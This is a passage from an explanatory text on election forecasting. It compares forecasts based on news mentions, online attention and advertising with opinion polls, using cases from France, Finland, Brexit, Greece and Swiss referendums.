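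Tests on other elections weakened the original claim more than the argument about Germany did. Gayo-Avello describes a study of the 2011 Dutch Senate election that found tweet counts to be poor predictors, and another of the 2011 Singapore election in which the error was much larger than in the German study. In an earlier paper, he had tried similar methods on the 2008 American presidential election, and they predicted that Barack Obama would win every state, including Texas.

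### Gayo-Avello's rules

After reading all the studies he could find, Gayo-Avello wrote, "I have not found a single paper predicting a future result." His first rule was therefore that anyone who claims to have a prediction method should use it on an election that has not happened yet, since there is always another one coming.

Several of his other rules also apply to news counts. The forecaster should define a "vote" and justify the definition, which for news means explaining why an article that names a candidate once counts as much as a profile. The method should also do substantially better than predicting that the incumbent will win; otherwise, he considers it a needlessly complicated version of that prediction. In a multi-party election, the equivalent benchmark is each party's last result, which newspaper counts only slightly improved on in the European elections. The forecaster should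 judge the forecast against the actual result, not polls. Rules about checking the age and location of Twitter users matter less for articles, but a forecaster still has to check whose news sites are in the database.

### Kaleida's forecasts for France

Kaleida, a company that analysed the output of about 20 American and British news organisations, published a forecast for the 2017 French presidential election in April, before the first round. In a blog post headed "Why Kaleida's data says Le Pen will win", its co-founder Matt McAlister (2017) predicted that Marine Le Pen would face either Emmanuel Macron or Jean-Luc Mélenchon in the run-off and beat him.

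He reasoned that coverage changes things only when people share it. Le Pen led on both counts, with 40 per cent of the articles about the candidates since January and 70 per cent of the Facebook shares. He did not turn these figures into vote shares. The table compares his article shares, read as vote-share forecasts, with the final first-round poll by the firm Elabe, reported in DW's *France presidential campaign overshadowed* (2017), and with the result, given in The Conversation's *How Marine Le Pen could win the French presidential election*.

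| Candidate | Share of Kaleida's articles (%) | Elabe's final poll (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron | 21 | 24 | 24.0 |
| Le Pen | 40 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Fillon | 30 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Mélenchon | 6 | 19.5 | 19.6 |

The article shares miss by 11.3 points on average and the poll by about 0.1. The poll's accuracy was partly luck, since no pollster can expect an error that small, but luck doesn't explain the 11-point gap.

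McAlister had warned before the vote that Kaleida tracked no French news sources. He also wrote that Le Pen was winning in the American and British media for reasons that had nothing to do with the French. This reliance on foreign coverage is a good reason not to publish a confident forecast. It is also the most likely explanation for Mélenchon's 6 per cent, since foreign editors took little interest in him until late in the campaign, although readers shared articles about him much more than average. French articles would probably have given a better forecast for Mélenchon, but they might not have corrected the figure for Fillon, whose scandal was even bigger news in France.

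After the first round, McAlister changed the forecast to Macron in *Monitoring attention data to predict the French Election*. Kaleida had found nearly 200 articles about Macron and 150 about Le Pen in the previous 24 hours, a mention share of about 57 per cent for Macron. Two days before the run-off, McAlister argued in *Macron's lead is narrower than the polls suggest* (2017) that attention was moving towards Le Pen, and that this should concern anyone who expected Macron to win 60 per cent. The final Elabe poll had Macron at 62 per cent, according to Euronews' *macon extends lead on final day of campaign* (2017). Macron won by 32 points (Ciruli, *French Pollsters Get It Right*), or roughly 66 to 34, so the polls had understated his lead rather than overstated it.

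After the result was known, McAlister published a chart that multiplied the number of articles about each finalist by those articles' Facebook shares. The chart ended with Macron ahead, which McAlister took as another case of shared coverage reflecting real events. Although Kaleida had published forecasts in advance, this chart is a back-test. Over about a month, the company had used article counts, share counts, shares per article, the tone of the coverage and finally the product of articles and shares. With so many measures and none chosen beforehand, one was likely to match the result.

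In June, McAlister admitted that Kaleida had overestimated how much English-language attention mattered to the French vote. He also wrote that Kaleida had made no forecast for the British general election because it needed more data.

### What Echobox published, and when

Echobox's forecasts for the same election are harder to judge, because the clearest account of them is its own review, written after the first round. Its tracker compared clicks and deliberately ignored how many articles were published about each candidate, according to Echobox's *French Election Tracker* (2017). If outlets published 500 articles about one candidate and 50 about another, and the typical article about each drew the same number of readers, both candidates got the same score.

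In the week of the first round, Echobox published the article arguing that Le Pen was unlikely to finish in the top two, but she came second. Echobox also pointed out there that it had noticed Mélenchon's strength a month earlier, before the polls showed him gaining. This was its best advance call, although he finished fourth.

The full order, with Fillon ahead of Le Pen, appears in the review Echobox wrote after the vote. The review quotes warnings about Fillon's scandals from an earlier article, so the company had evidently discussed the problem before it knew the result. Echobox acknowledged that no forecast from online data had named both finalists correctly. But it described its view of Le Pen as a correct prediction that she had little chance of beating Macron, which is a much safer claim than that she would miss the run-off. Two weeks later, the company wrote that gaps in its knowledge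 of where her supporters got their news had not affected the accuracy of its first-round prediction for her.

Echobox published a forecast for the run-off in the last two days before the vote. It expected Macron to win decisively, but by a margin that might be much smaller than the 20 to 25 points in the polls. Macron had drawn more attention than Le Pen just over 60 per cent of the time over the whole campaign, but she almost closed the gap in the final week, while the polls moved towards him. Echobox and Kaleida made the same mistake about the margin using different data. Echobox counted clicks in France, and Kaleida counted articles and shares in English.

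A third company, Predata, made a more modest claim and did better. The Atlantic Council reported that on 26 April, when polls gave Macron a 20-point lead, Predata found little in its online signals, such as engagement with YouTube videos, to cast doubt on the polls. The forecast was sound, but nearly all of the information in it came from the polls.

### Finland in 2023

*Candidate vote prediction in open-list systems* (Vepsäläinen, 2026) describes the most carefully documented advance forecast here, though the forecast doesn't use news. Vepsäläinen predicted the votes of each of the 2,424 candidates in Finland's parliamentary election of 2 April 2023, and published the forecast on his university's website and in local newspapers on 17 March, 16 days before the vote. Finns vote for a named candidate on a party's list, so national polls are little help in predicting which individuals will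 win seats.

A machine-learning model estimated the relation between candidates' characteristics and their votes from the 2015 and 2019 elections. The online data were each candidate's Facebook likes and Twitter followers, which Vepsäläinen treats as a measure of the following a candidate has built up, not of public opinion. The other inputs included earlier election results, political experience and the campaign budget that candidates reported to a voting advice website. On average, votes at the previous parliamentary election affected the predictions most, followed by the budget and then Facebook likes.

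The forecast correctly identified 150 of the 200 winners. Predicting that all 170 sitting members who stood again would win would have identified 139. This comparison slightly favours the model, which had 200 guesses rather than 170. With 30 more guesses, the simple rule would have matched the model by getting 11 of them right, although newcomers are harder to predict.

Adding up the candidates' predicted votes gives party forecasts with a mean absolute error of 1.62 points, compared with 1.82 for repeating the last election's result and 0.72 for the average of the polls. The 1.62 comes from a version that Vepsäläinen revised after the election by fixing errors in the budget data and adding each candidate's position on the ballot. The revised version correctly predicted 151 winners, one more than the original, so the changes made little difference. He published the code and data for both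 versions, so others can check this.

Most of the error came from a few parties. The model predicted 10.6 per cent for the Greens, close to the 11.5 they had won in 2019, but they fell to 7.0. The polls had them at 8.7. A model trained on past votes and followers adjusts slowly when a party loses support during the campaign. News counts might change faster, but the German and French cases show that they might move in the wrong direction.

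Vepsäläinen had been making such forecasts since 2015. His thesis, *Forecasting Future Events with Publicly Accessible Online Data* (2025), covers three elections and reports that accuracy improved over time but stayed below that of poll-based forecasts. A record like this is better evidence than one good forecast because it includes the years when the method did badly.

### What to fix before the vote

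A forecaster could apply a rule from an earlier study unchanged to an upcoming election, which would leave little to adjust after the result. Examples of such rules are Yasseri and Bright's line for newspaper articles, Erokhin's line for Google searches and Fronzetti Colladon's one-week lead.

Someone designing a new forecast has to make these choices first and write them down. For the invented mayoral race between Marsh, Novak, Frost and Quinn, the plan might look like this:

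| Setting | Example of a fixed rule |
|---|---|
| Options | Every candidate on the ballot, with those below 3 per cent in the latest polls combined as "others" |
| Sources | A named list of 40 sites, searched in one named database |
| Search words | The surname within ten words of "mayor" or "election" |
| Counting | Each article once for each candidate it names, ignoring copies on the same site |
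| Window | The seven days that end a week before the vote |
| Conversion | Vote share = 5 + 0.8 × mention share |
| Unusual events | Replace any daily count above three times the candidate's median day with that limit |
| Scoring | Mean absolute error, compared with the last result and the last poll average |
| Publication | Six days before the vote, with a range for each candidate and for the lead |

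The rule for unusual events is the easiest to leave vague. Before the run-off in France, Echobox planned to watch for spikes caused by stories about corruption or gross incompetence, but not by controversial policies. That distinction is sensible, but two people could apply it differently to the same story, and the forecaster would be deciding with a preferred candidate or an expected result in mind. A numerical limit is cruder but leaves no room for such judgment. But it would not have been enough for Fillon, because his scandal lasted for months and raised his median as well.

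Publishing in advance also doesn't protect against tuning the forecast to the polls. A forecaster who has computed all 48 versions a week before the vote can publish whichever is closest to the latest poll average. If the polls turn out to be right, the forecast will look excellent despite adding nothing to them. To avoid this, the forecaster should use earlier elections to choose the settings before the campaign articles exist, and post them somewhere that records the date. Forecasters who can't decide between versions can publish all of them, as long as they say beforehand which one is the main forecast or that they will use the average.

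Even a forecast that meets all these conditions can succeed by luck. If a news count and the last election's result were equally good predictors, the news count would come closer half the time. Over five elections, it would come closer in all five about 3 per cent of the time, and in at least four about 19 per cent of the time. The forecaster therefore has to announce in advance which elections the test will cover and report every one of them, including any in which a scandal makes the forecast badly wrong.

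## Comparison with polls in referendums and in candidate races

The plan for the invented mayoral race scored the news forecast against the last result and the last poll average. The poll average is harder to beat, so a forecaster should know how accurate polls usually are before deciding whether counting articles is worth the effort.

### How accurate polls are

*Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, by Jennings and Wlezien, makes the widest comparison, covering more than 30,000 national polls and the results of 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. For each day, they averaged the available polls and measured the gap between each party's or candidate's average and its vote share. The average gap was close to 4 points 150 to 200 days before the vote, about 3 points 50 days before, and just under 2 points on the eve of the vote. The table gives their figures for the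 final week.

| Polls in the final week | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| All elections | 2.03 |
| Presidential elections | 2.70 |
| Legislative elections | 1.83 |
| Legislative, proportional representation | 1.62 |
| Legislative, one seat per district | 2.28 |
| Legislative, parties with at least 20 per cent | 2.28 |
| Legislative, smaller parties | 1.29 |

Random sampling accounts for the smaller part of these errors. In the 16 countries for which Jennings and Wlezien had sample sizes, sampling alone should have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8. The rest comes from problems a larger sample can't fix, such as people who refuse to answer, wrong guesses about who will vote, and voters who change their minds. Polls have not become less accurate over time, despite a sharp fall in response rates.

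Polls of the same election also tend to have similar errors. *A Moving Target?* analyses 794 campaign polls from Britain's 21 post-war general elections and attributes a substantial part of the variation in error to differences between elections. When one pollster overestimates Labour, the others often do too, and averaging their polls does not remove the shared error. This is the best reason to look for a second source of information. Even a fairly crude measure would be valuable if its errors were unrelated to the pollsters' errors.

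Forecasts from news attention would still start out much less accurate than polls. *The quality of opinion polling in parliamentary elections* compares 40,139 polls from 37 countries with the results and reports a correlation of about 0.99 for the last few days before the vote. For newspaper mentions in European elections, the correlation was 0.84. If vote shares were equally spread out in both cases, those correlations would mean typical errors of about 1.5 points for polls and 5.7 points for newspaper mentions. The paper describes it as difficult to see how other data, such as Wikipedia page views, could make polls more accurate.

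Polls also do well in forecasts published in advance. Kennedy, Wojcik and Lazer (2017), in *Improving election prediction internationally*, built models for elections in which voters choose the head of the executive directly. They used data from more than 500 elections in 86 countries, with polls for 146 election rounds. According to the University of Houston's summary, *Study suggests polling is still best predictor of election outcomes* (2017), they submitted forecasts two weeks before each of 11 Latin American elections and correctly predicted the winner in 10. In a second live test, covering direct executive elections worldwide from mid-2013, they correctly predicted the winner in 80.5 per cent. These figures count winners, so they don't show how close the forecast vote shares were. Polls were the most useful predictor, even in countries with little history of polling, while economic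 growth helped little.

Polling error in recent American elections has varied from year to year. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, found that 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign missed the margin between the candidates by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. Polls did worse in the November 2026 midterms. The pollster Morris (2026) calculated that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998. In Georgia's Senate race the miss was almost 10 points. Keeter (2026) stresses in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that polls got the overall direction right. They got the winner wrong in a few races, including the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race, where the Republican led the final average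 but the Democrat won, according to Stevenson's *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

### What a fair comparison needs

A news forecast can seem to beat the polls just because the forecaster measured the two differently. The most obvious difference is in dates, as in the Italian back-tests, where the polls were older than the articles. Jennings and Wlezien date each poll by the middle day of its fieldwork, and articles can be dated the same way. A count covering days 13 to 7 before the vote has its middle on day 10, so the fair comparison is with the average of polls centred on day 10 or earlier.

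Both forecasts must also cover the same options. Suppose a poll has Marsh on 36 per cent, Novak on 30, Frost on 14, Quinn on 8 and 12 per cent undecided. The four candidates' poll shares add up to 88, while their mention shares add up to 100, so the poll will seem to underestimate almost every candidate. Dividing each poll share by 0.88 makes the total 100 and gives 40.9, 34.1, 15.9 and 9.1. Evans notes that the standard measures of polling error depend on how the researcher treats undecided voters. In this example, the adjustment raises each of the two leaders by more than four points.

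American analysts usually report a poll's error on the lead, which in a two-candidate race is twice the error on each candidate's share. Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* explains that a 3-point error on the lead is about 1.5 points on the vote share. The 2024 polls were off by 3.3 points on the lead, or about 1.7 points per share, so a news forecast with an average error of 3 points per share would be less accurate than those polls.

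Typical errors, which are the square root of the average squared miss, also tend to be larger than mean absolute errors. For polls of legislative elections, Jennings and Wlezien report a mean absolute error of 1.83 points with a standard deviation of 1.56, which gives a typical error of √(1.83² + 1.56²), or 2.4 points. The comparable figure for newspaper mentions is 5.7 points.

The comparison also depends on which poll is used. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) ranked five pollsters by their average error on the lead in six close Senate races in 2026, from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. A news-based forecast with an average error between those figures would beat Emerson but not the New York Times and Siena. Choosing the most accurate poll after the vote would also make the comparison unfair. *Polls missed bigger on the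 midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that AtlasIntel's final national poll for the House of Representatives came within 0.3 points of the lead it projected from the vote count, while the polling average missed by about 4. The average is the right benchmark because a forecaster can choose it before the vote without guessing which firm will be most accurate.

The comparison should also use the same elections for both methods because, as *Just a Difficult Election to Poll?* points out, a larger error may mean only that the election was harder to predict. A 4-point error from a news count in a volatile multi-party contest could be a better performance than a 2-point error from polls in a stable race.

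### Whether attention adds anything to polls

A forecast can lose to the polls and still improve on them. If polls put Marsh 2 points too high and the article count puts Marsh 2 points too low, their average is exactly right. The useful question is therefore whether the count contains anything that the polls lack, and a regression of past results on both can answer it:

result = a + b × poll share + c × mention share

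If c is close to zero, then among candidates with the same poll rating, those with more coverage did no better than those with less. Yasseri and Bright's model works the same way, but combines news share with the last national result instead of polls.

A simpler version needs only subtraction. For each past race, the forecaster subtracts the leading candidate's poll share from the mention share, and separately from the result. If coverage adds information, the polls should have been too low where coverage was higher than the polls, and too high where it was lower. In five invented races:

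| Race | Mention share minus poll | Result minus poll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +1 |
| 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | +8 | −2 |
| 4 | +2 | +2 |
| 5 | −6 | 0 |

The slope is the sum of the products of the two columns divided by the sum of the squares of the first, or 2 / 220, which is about 0.01. So the forecaster should move the poll figure about 1 per cent of the way towards the mention share. But the uncertainty around the slope runs from about −0.3 to +0.3, so five races are too few to tell whether coverage should get a third of the weight or none.

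The size of the best weight depends on three numbers: the typical error of the polls (p), the typical error of the calibrated attention forecast (q), and the correlation between the two errors (r). The correlation is high if the count tends to be too high for the same candidates as the polls. If neither forecast is biased on average, the weight on attention that makes the combined error smallest is

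weight = (p² − r × p × q) / (p² + q² − 2 × r × p × q)

If the typical error is 2 points for polls (p) and 5 for attention share (q), and the correlation between the errors (r) is 0.3, then r × p × q is 3. The best weight on attention is therefore (4 − 3) / (4 + 25 − 6), or 1/23, which is about 4 per cent. If Marsh has 38 per cent in the polls and 44 per cent of news attention, the best combined forecast is 38.3 per cent. Combining the two reduces the typical error from 2 points to 1.99.

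With uncorrelated errors, the weight rises to 4/29, or about 14 per cent, and the error falls to 1.86, which would be a small improvement. At a correlation of 0.4, the numerator is zero and attention gets no weight. Above 0.4, the weight is negative, which moves the poll figure away from the count. In general, attention gets a positive weight only if the correlation is smaller than the polls' error divided by the attention forecast's error, which is 2/5 here.

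| Poll error | Attention error | Correlation | Best weight on attention (%) | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.3 | 18 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 37 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.3 | 1 | 5.00 |

Most of the gain appears when polls are poor and attention is nearly as accurate as they are. The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the three numbers, but in practice they must be estimated from data. To show that the weight on attention differs from zero, a forecaster would need about 25 independent races under the assumptions in the first row, where the weight is 14 per cent, and about 360 under those in the second, where it is 4 per cent.

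The correlation is the hardest of the three to guess. There is a decent argument that it is low. Morris attributes most of the 2026 miss to pollsters' models of who would vote. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14, while public polls showed them ahead by about 9. A count of articles involves no such model, so it avoids that source of error. But if journalists follow the polls, the pollsters' mistake also affects the count. Both methods also miss voters who change their minds on the last weekend, which pushes the two errors in the same direction.

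### Why referendums are harder to poll

News counts seem to have more room to improve on polls in referendums than in candidate races, because referendum polls are less accurate. Jennings and Wlezien left referendums out. Fisher and Renwick (2016), in *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums*, examined 99 national referendums since 1990 in democracies other than Switzerland, and averaged up to six polls from the last ten days before each. The status quo did 3.3 points better than the polls on average. In 19 of the 99, the polls were off by more than 10 points, some by more than 20 or even 40. Without these extreme misses, the status quo did 1.5 points better than the polls.

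They also list 34 referendums in which the final polls had the option for change between 40 and 60 per cent. The average gap between polls and result is about 2.8 points, and in five of the 34 the polls had the wrong side ahead. This understates the usual error, because the list contains no miss above 10 points. They had apparently set those cases aside. Even so, the polls were useful, since a forecast of 50 per cent for each side would have missed by about 5.2 points on average.

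In the ten British referendums for which Fisher and Renwick (2016) had several polls, the final week's polls overestimated the vote for change by 2.25 points on average. In five of them, the result fell outside the range of polls from the last month.

Weighting a sample to match the last election's result is one of pollsters' best tools, but a one-off referendum has no previous vote on the same question to match. AAPOR notes that because most Americans voted in 2024 as they had in 2020, a pollster who knew who would turn out and how each of them had voted last time could have predicted the result almost perfectly. In a referendum, past general election votes are a poor substitute when the parties are divided on the question. Chile's 2022 referendum on a new constitution was even harder to poll, because compulsory voting brought in many people who had not voted in earlier elections. The last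 polls before the publication ban had Reject ahead, but by much less than its final margin of 24 points.

The best-known failure of referendum polling is Greece in July 2015, when voters had to accept or refuse the creditors' terms for a bailout. Fisher and Renwick's polling average put acceptance at 48 per cent, but it got 38.7. Number Cruncher's *Why are the polls getting it wrong in so many countries?* used its own average and put the error on the margin at 22.9 points, slightly more than the three worst British general election errors combined. Polls for the Greek general election that January had been fairly accurate, which suggests that the problem was the referendum rather than Greek polling.

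### Counting coverage of a side

A referendum has only two options, so the arithmetic is simple, and overestimating one side's share means underestimating the other's by the same amount. It is much harder to tell which side an article is about. The table lists five referendums outside Italy, with the answers a forecaster would have to search for. The last column shows how far off a forecast of an even split would have been, which is relevant because of the broadcasting rules discussed below.

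| Referendum | Answers | Share for the first answer (%) | Error of a 50–50 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, independence, 2014 | Yes / No | 44.7 | 5.3 |
| Greece, bailout terms, 2015 | Yes / No | 38.7 | 11.3 |
| United Kingdom, European Union, 2016 | Leave / Remain | 51.9 | 1.9 |
| Chile, constitution, 2022 | Approve / Reject | 38.1 | 11.9 |
| Australia, Indigenous Voice, 2023 | Yes / No | 39.9 | 10.1 |

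Ordinary uses of "no" are as much of a problem in English as in Italian. "Leave" and "remain" are also everyday verbs, as in "ministers will leave the meeting" or "questions remain". Chile's answers, *apruebo* ("I approve") and *rechazo* ("I reject"), are easier to count because *apruebo* is rare in news prose outside quotations. But *rechazo* is also the ordinary noun for "rejection", so the two words would have different rates of stray mentions.

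Using news attention to political leaders as a proxy for attention to each side would have made the Italian referendum forecast worse in most weeks. Leaders are also hard to assign to sides, because referendum campaigns often split parties, and some politicians support neither side or switch during the campaign.

Broadcasters create a different distortion by pulling mention shares towards 50 per cent. In Britain they must treat both sides with due impartiality, a rule that doesn't bind newspapers. Loughborough University's *TV broadcasters more balanced in EU Referendum debate* (2016) found that television divided quotation time between the sides more evenly than the press did during the Brexit campaign. A perfectly balanced broadcaster gives each side half of the mentions whether the country is divided 52–48 or 62–38. Broadcasters also run some of the largest news websites. If they supplied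 60 per cent of the articles in a database, split evenly, and the other sites gave one side 70 per cent of their mentions, that side's overall share would be 58 per cent.

This pull toward an even split makes a news count look better than it is in close referendums and much worse in lopsided ones. Forecasting an even split would have been off by 1.9 points for Brexit, closer than most of the final polls, but by 10 points or more in Greece, Chile and Australia.

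### Brexit, counted several ways

Two research centres measured British media coverage of the 2016 referendum, using newspapers or television rather than online news. Loughborough University's *Media coverage of the EU Referendum (report 5)* (2016) covers weekday reporting from 6 May to 22 June in ten newspapers and on five television news programmes. *UK Press Coverage of the EU Referendum*, by Levy, Aslan and Bironzo, analyses 2,378 articles from nine newspapers, sampled on two days a week over the four-month campaign. Leave won 51.9 per cent of the vote. The table's forecasts for Leave are its share of the non-neutral items in each count.

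| What they counted | Source | Leave's share (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances of the 30 most prominent politicians | Loughborough University | 47.6 | −4.3 |
| Boris Johnson's appearances against David Cameron's | Loughborough University | 43.2 | −8.7 |
| Balance of press coverage | Loughborough University | 60 | +8.1 |
| The same, weighted by circulation | Loughborough University | 80 | +28.1 |
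| Articles favouring a side | Levy and colleagues | 60.3 | +8.4 |
| The same, weighted by readership | Levy and colleagues | 68.6 | +16.7 |
| Articles citing each side's campaigners | Levy and colleagues | 74 | +22.1 |

The first row, which is the closest to a mention share, shows Remain ahead. Cameron appeared more than anyone else because he was prime minister as well as the leading voice for Remain. A forecaster who used the coverage of the two leading campaigners to predict their sides' vote shares would have been almost 9 points off. One of the thirty politicians, Sarah Wollaston, switched from Leave to Remain during the campaign.

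The other measures pointed to the right winner, but most polls did not. *Why Do Polls Fail?* (2021) quotes the British Polling Council's finding that all seven final polls by its members overstated Remain, four of them clearly, and that only one had Leave ahead. However, this result is weak evidence that newspaper counts can forecast a vote. The best-selling papers had been hostile to the European Union for decades, as Levy and colleagues describe, and would presumably have printed much the same articles if Remain had been heading for a win. The newspaper counts also pointed to a landslide, but the vote was nearly tied.

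Weighting by audience, which Fronzetti Colladon recommends for online news, made the error two or three times as large. The papers with the most readers were also among the most partisan, so giving them more weight reflected what readers saw more closely but moved the forecast away from the result. This would make sense if many people read a paper for its football or crosswords, or choose one that already agrees with them. It is some evidence against the idea that coverage wins votes in proportion to its reach.

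The polls had smaller errors than any of these counts. YouGov's poll on the day of the referendum put Remain at 52 per cent, an error of 3.9 points. *Brexit was not a polling failure* gives comparable figures for Remain from other methods: 53.3 per cent from betting markets, 55.1 from experts and 52.0 from asking citizens who would win.

### Swiss referendum advertisements

Switzerland votes on national questions about four times a year, which makes it a good place to test measures of attention in referendums. Capozzi (2025), in *The Direct Democracy Paradox*, did this for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. From about 40,000 political advertisements from 2021 to 2025, he selected those that appeared in the 30 days before a vote. A language model then labelled whether each one concerned a referendum and whether it supported Yes or No. Capozzi checked a random sample of 100 by hand and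 found all the labels correct. He then added up each side's impressions, the number of times its advertisements appeared on a screen, for 42 referendums.

The ratio of Yes impressions to No impressions had a rank correlation of 0.39 with approval. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Approved proposals had significantly more Yes impressions than rejected ones, but the number of No impressions made no significant difference.

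Capozzi calls the link between advertising and outcome strong in his discussion, but 0.39 is moderate, as he says when he reports it. The ranking by advertising accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in the ranking by outcome. He also warns that popularity may explain the link, since a proposal with broad support attracts money for its Yes campaign and then passes because of that support. Advertising would still be useful for forecasting in that case. It is only loosely comparable to news, however, because campaigns buy impressions while editors choose articles, and a rich campaign can buy many impressions for an unpopular cause. The study also concerns whether proposals passed, so it gives no formula for converting attention into vote shares.

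### Where candidate races leave room for attention

A national election with a dozen recent polls roughly matches the second row of the weights table, and counting articles is not worth doing there. It can help in races where polls are old, rare or unreliable.

News attention can add more to polls in crowded primaries, where polls are few and voters who can choose among ten candidates from the same party switch easily. Even in national presidential elections, Jennings and Wlezien found an average error of 5.9 points in polls taken 200 days before the vote. If a primary's polls have a typical error of 5 points and the attention forecast has one of 6, attention deserves more than a third of the weight, and the combined error falls to about 4.4. But the attention error may be much larger than 6 points. Donald Trump's share of cable news mentions was far above his support, and an attention forecast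 with a typical error of 15 points would get a weight of 1 per cent. This risk is high in primaries because they have many newcomers, whose newsworthiness nobody can calibrate in advance.

Polls are also scarce below the top of the ballot. In 2024, according to AAPOR, American firms polled the presidential race in the states about twice as often as nationally, and most of the state polls came from seven swing states. House districts are polled only sporadically, and campaigns often pay for the polls, which is why Stevenson left them out of his ranking. Campaigns rarely publish polls that show them losing. In an unpolled district, there is no poll average to compare with a forecast from news counts, but the forecast still has to be more accurate than the last result, adjusted for how the national polls have moved since. The counts may also be very small. If 60 articles in a district name the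 two candidates, split 33 to 27, moving three articles from one candidate to the other would make it a tie.

Counting news during a ban on publishing polls helps less than it seems, although this is the case that people who count news mention most often. In Jennings and Wlezien, the average poll error falls from about 3 points to just under 2 over the last fifty days of a campaign. If it falls steadily, a fifteen-day embargo raises the error of the latest published polls by about a third of a point. With a poll error of 2.3 instead of 2, an attention error still at 5 and a correlation of 0.3, the best weight on attention is 8 per cent, which reduces the error by 0.03 points compared with polls alone. The count helps much more only if the embargo hides a large change in support, which can happen. *The quality of opinion polling in parliamentary elections* cites research that links part of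 the polling failure of 2006 to Italy's fifteen-day embargo, and the outdated polls before the Rome run-off are another example.

Where the law bans all election polls, forecasters can calibrate news counts only against earlier results. Many of these governments probably also influence what news sites publish, in which case mention shares reflect whom the government wants voters to read about.
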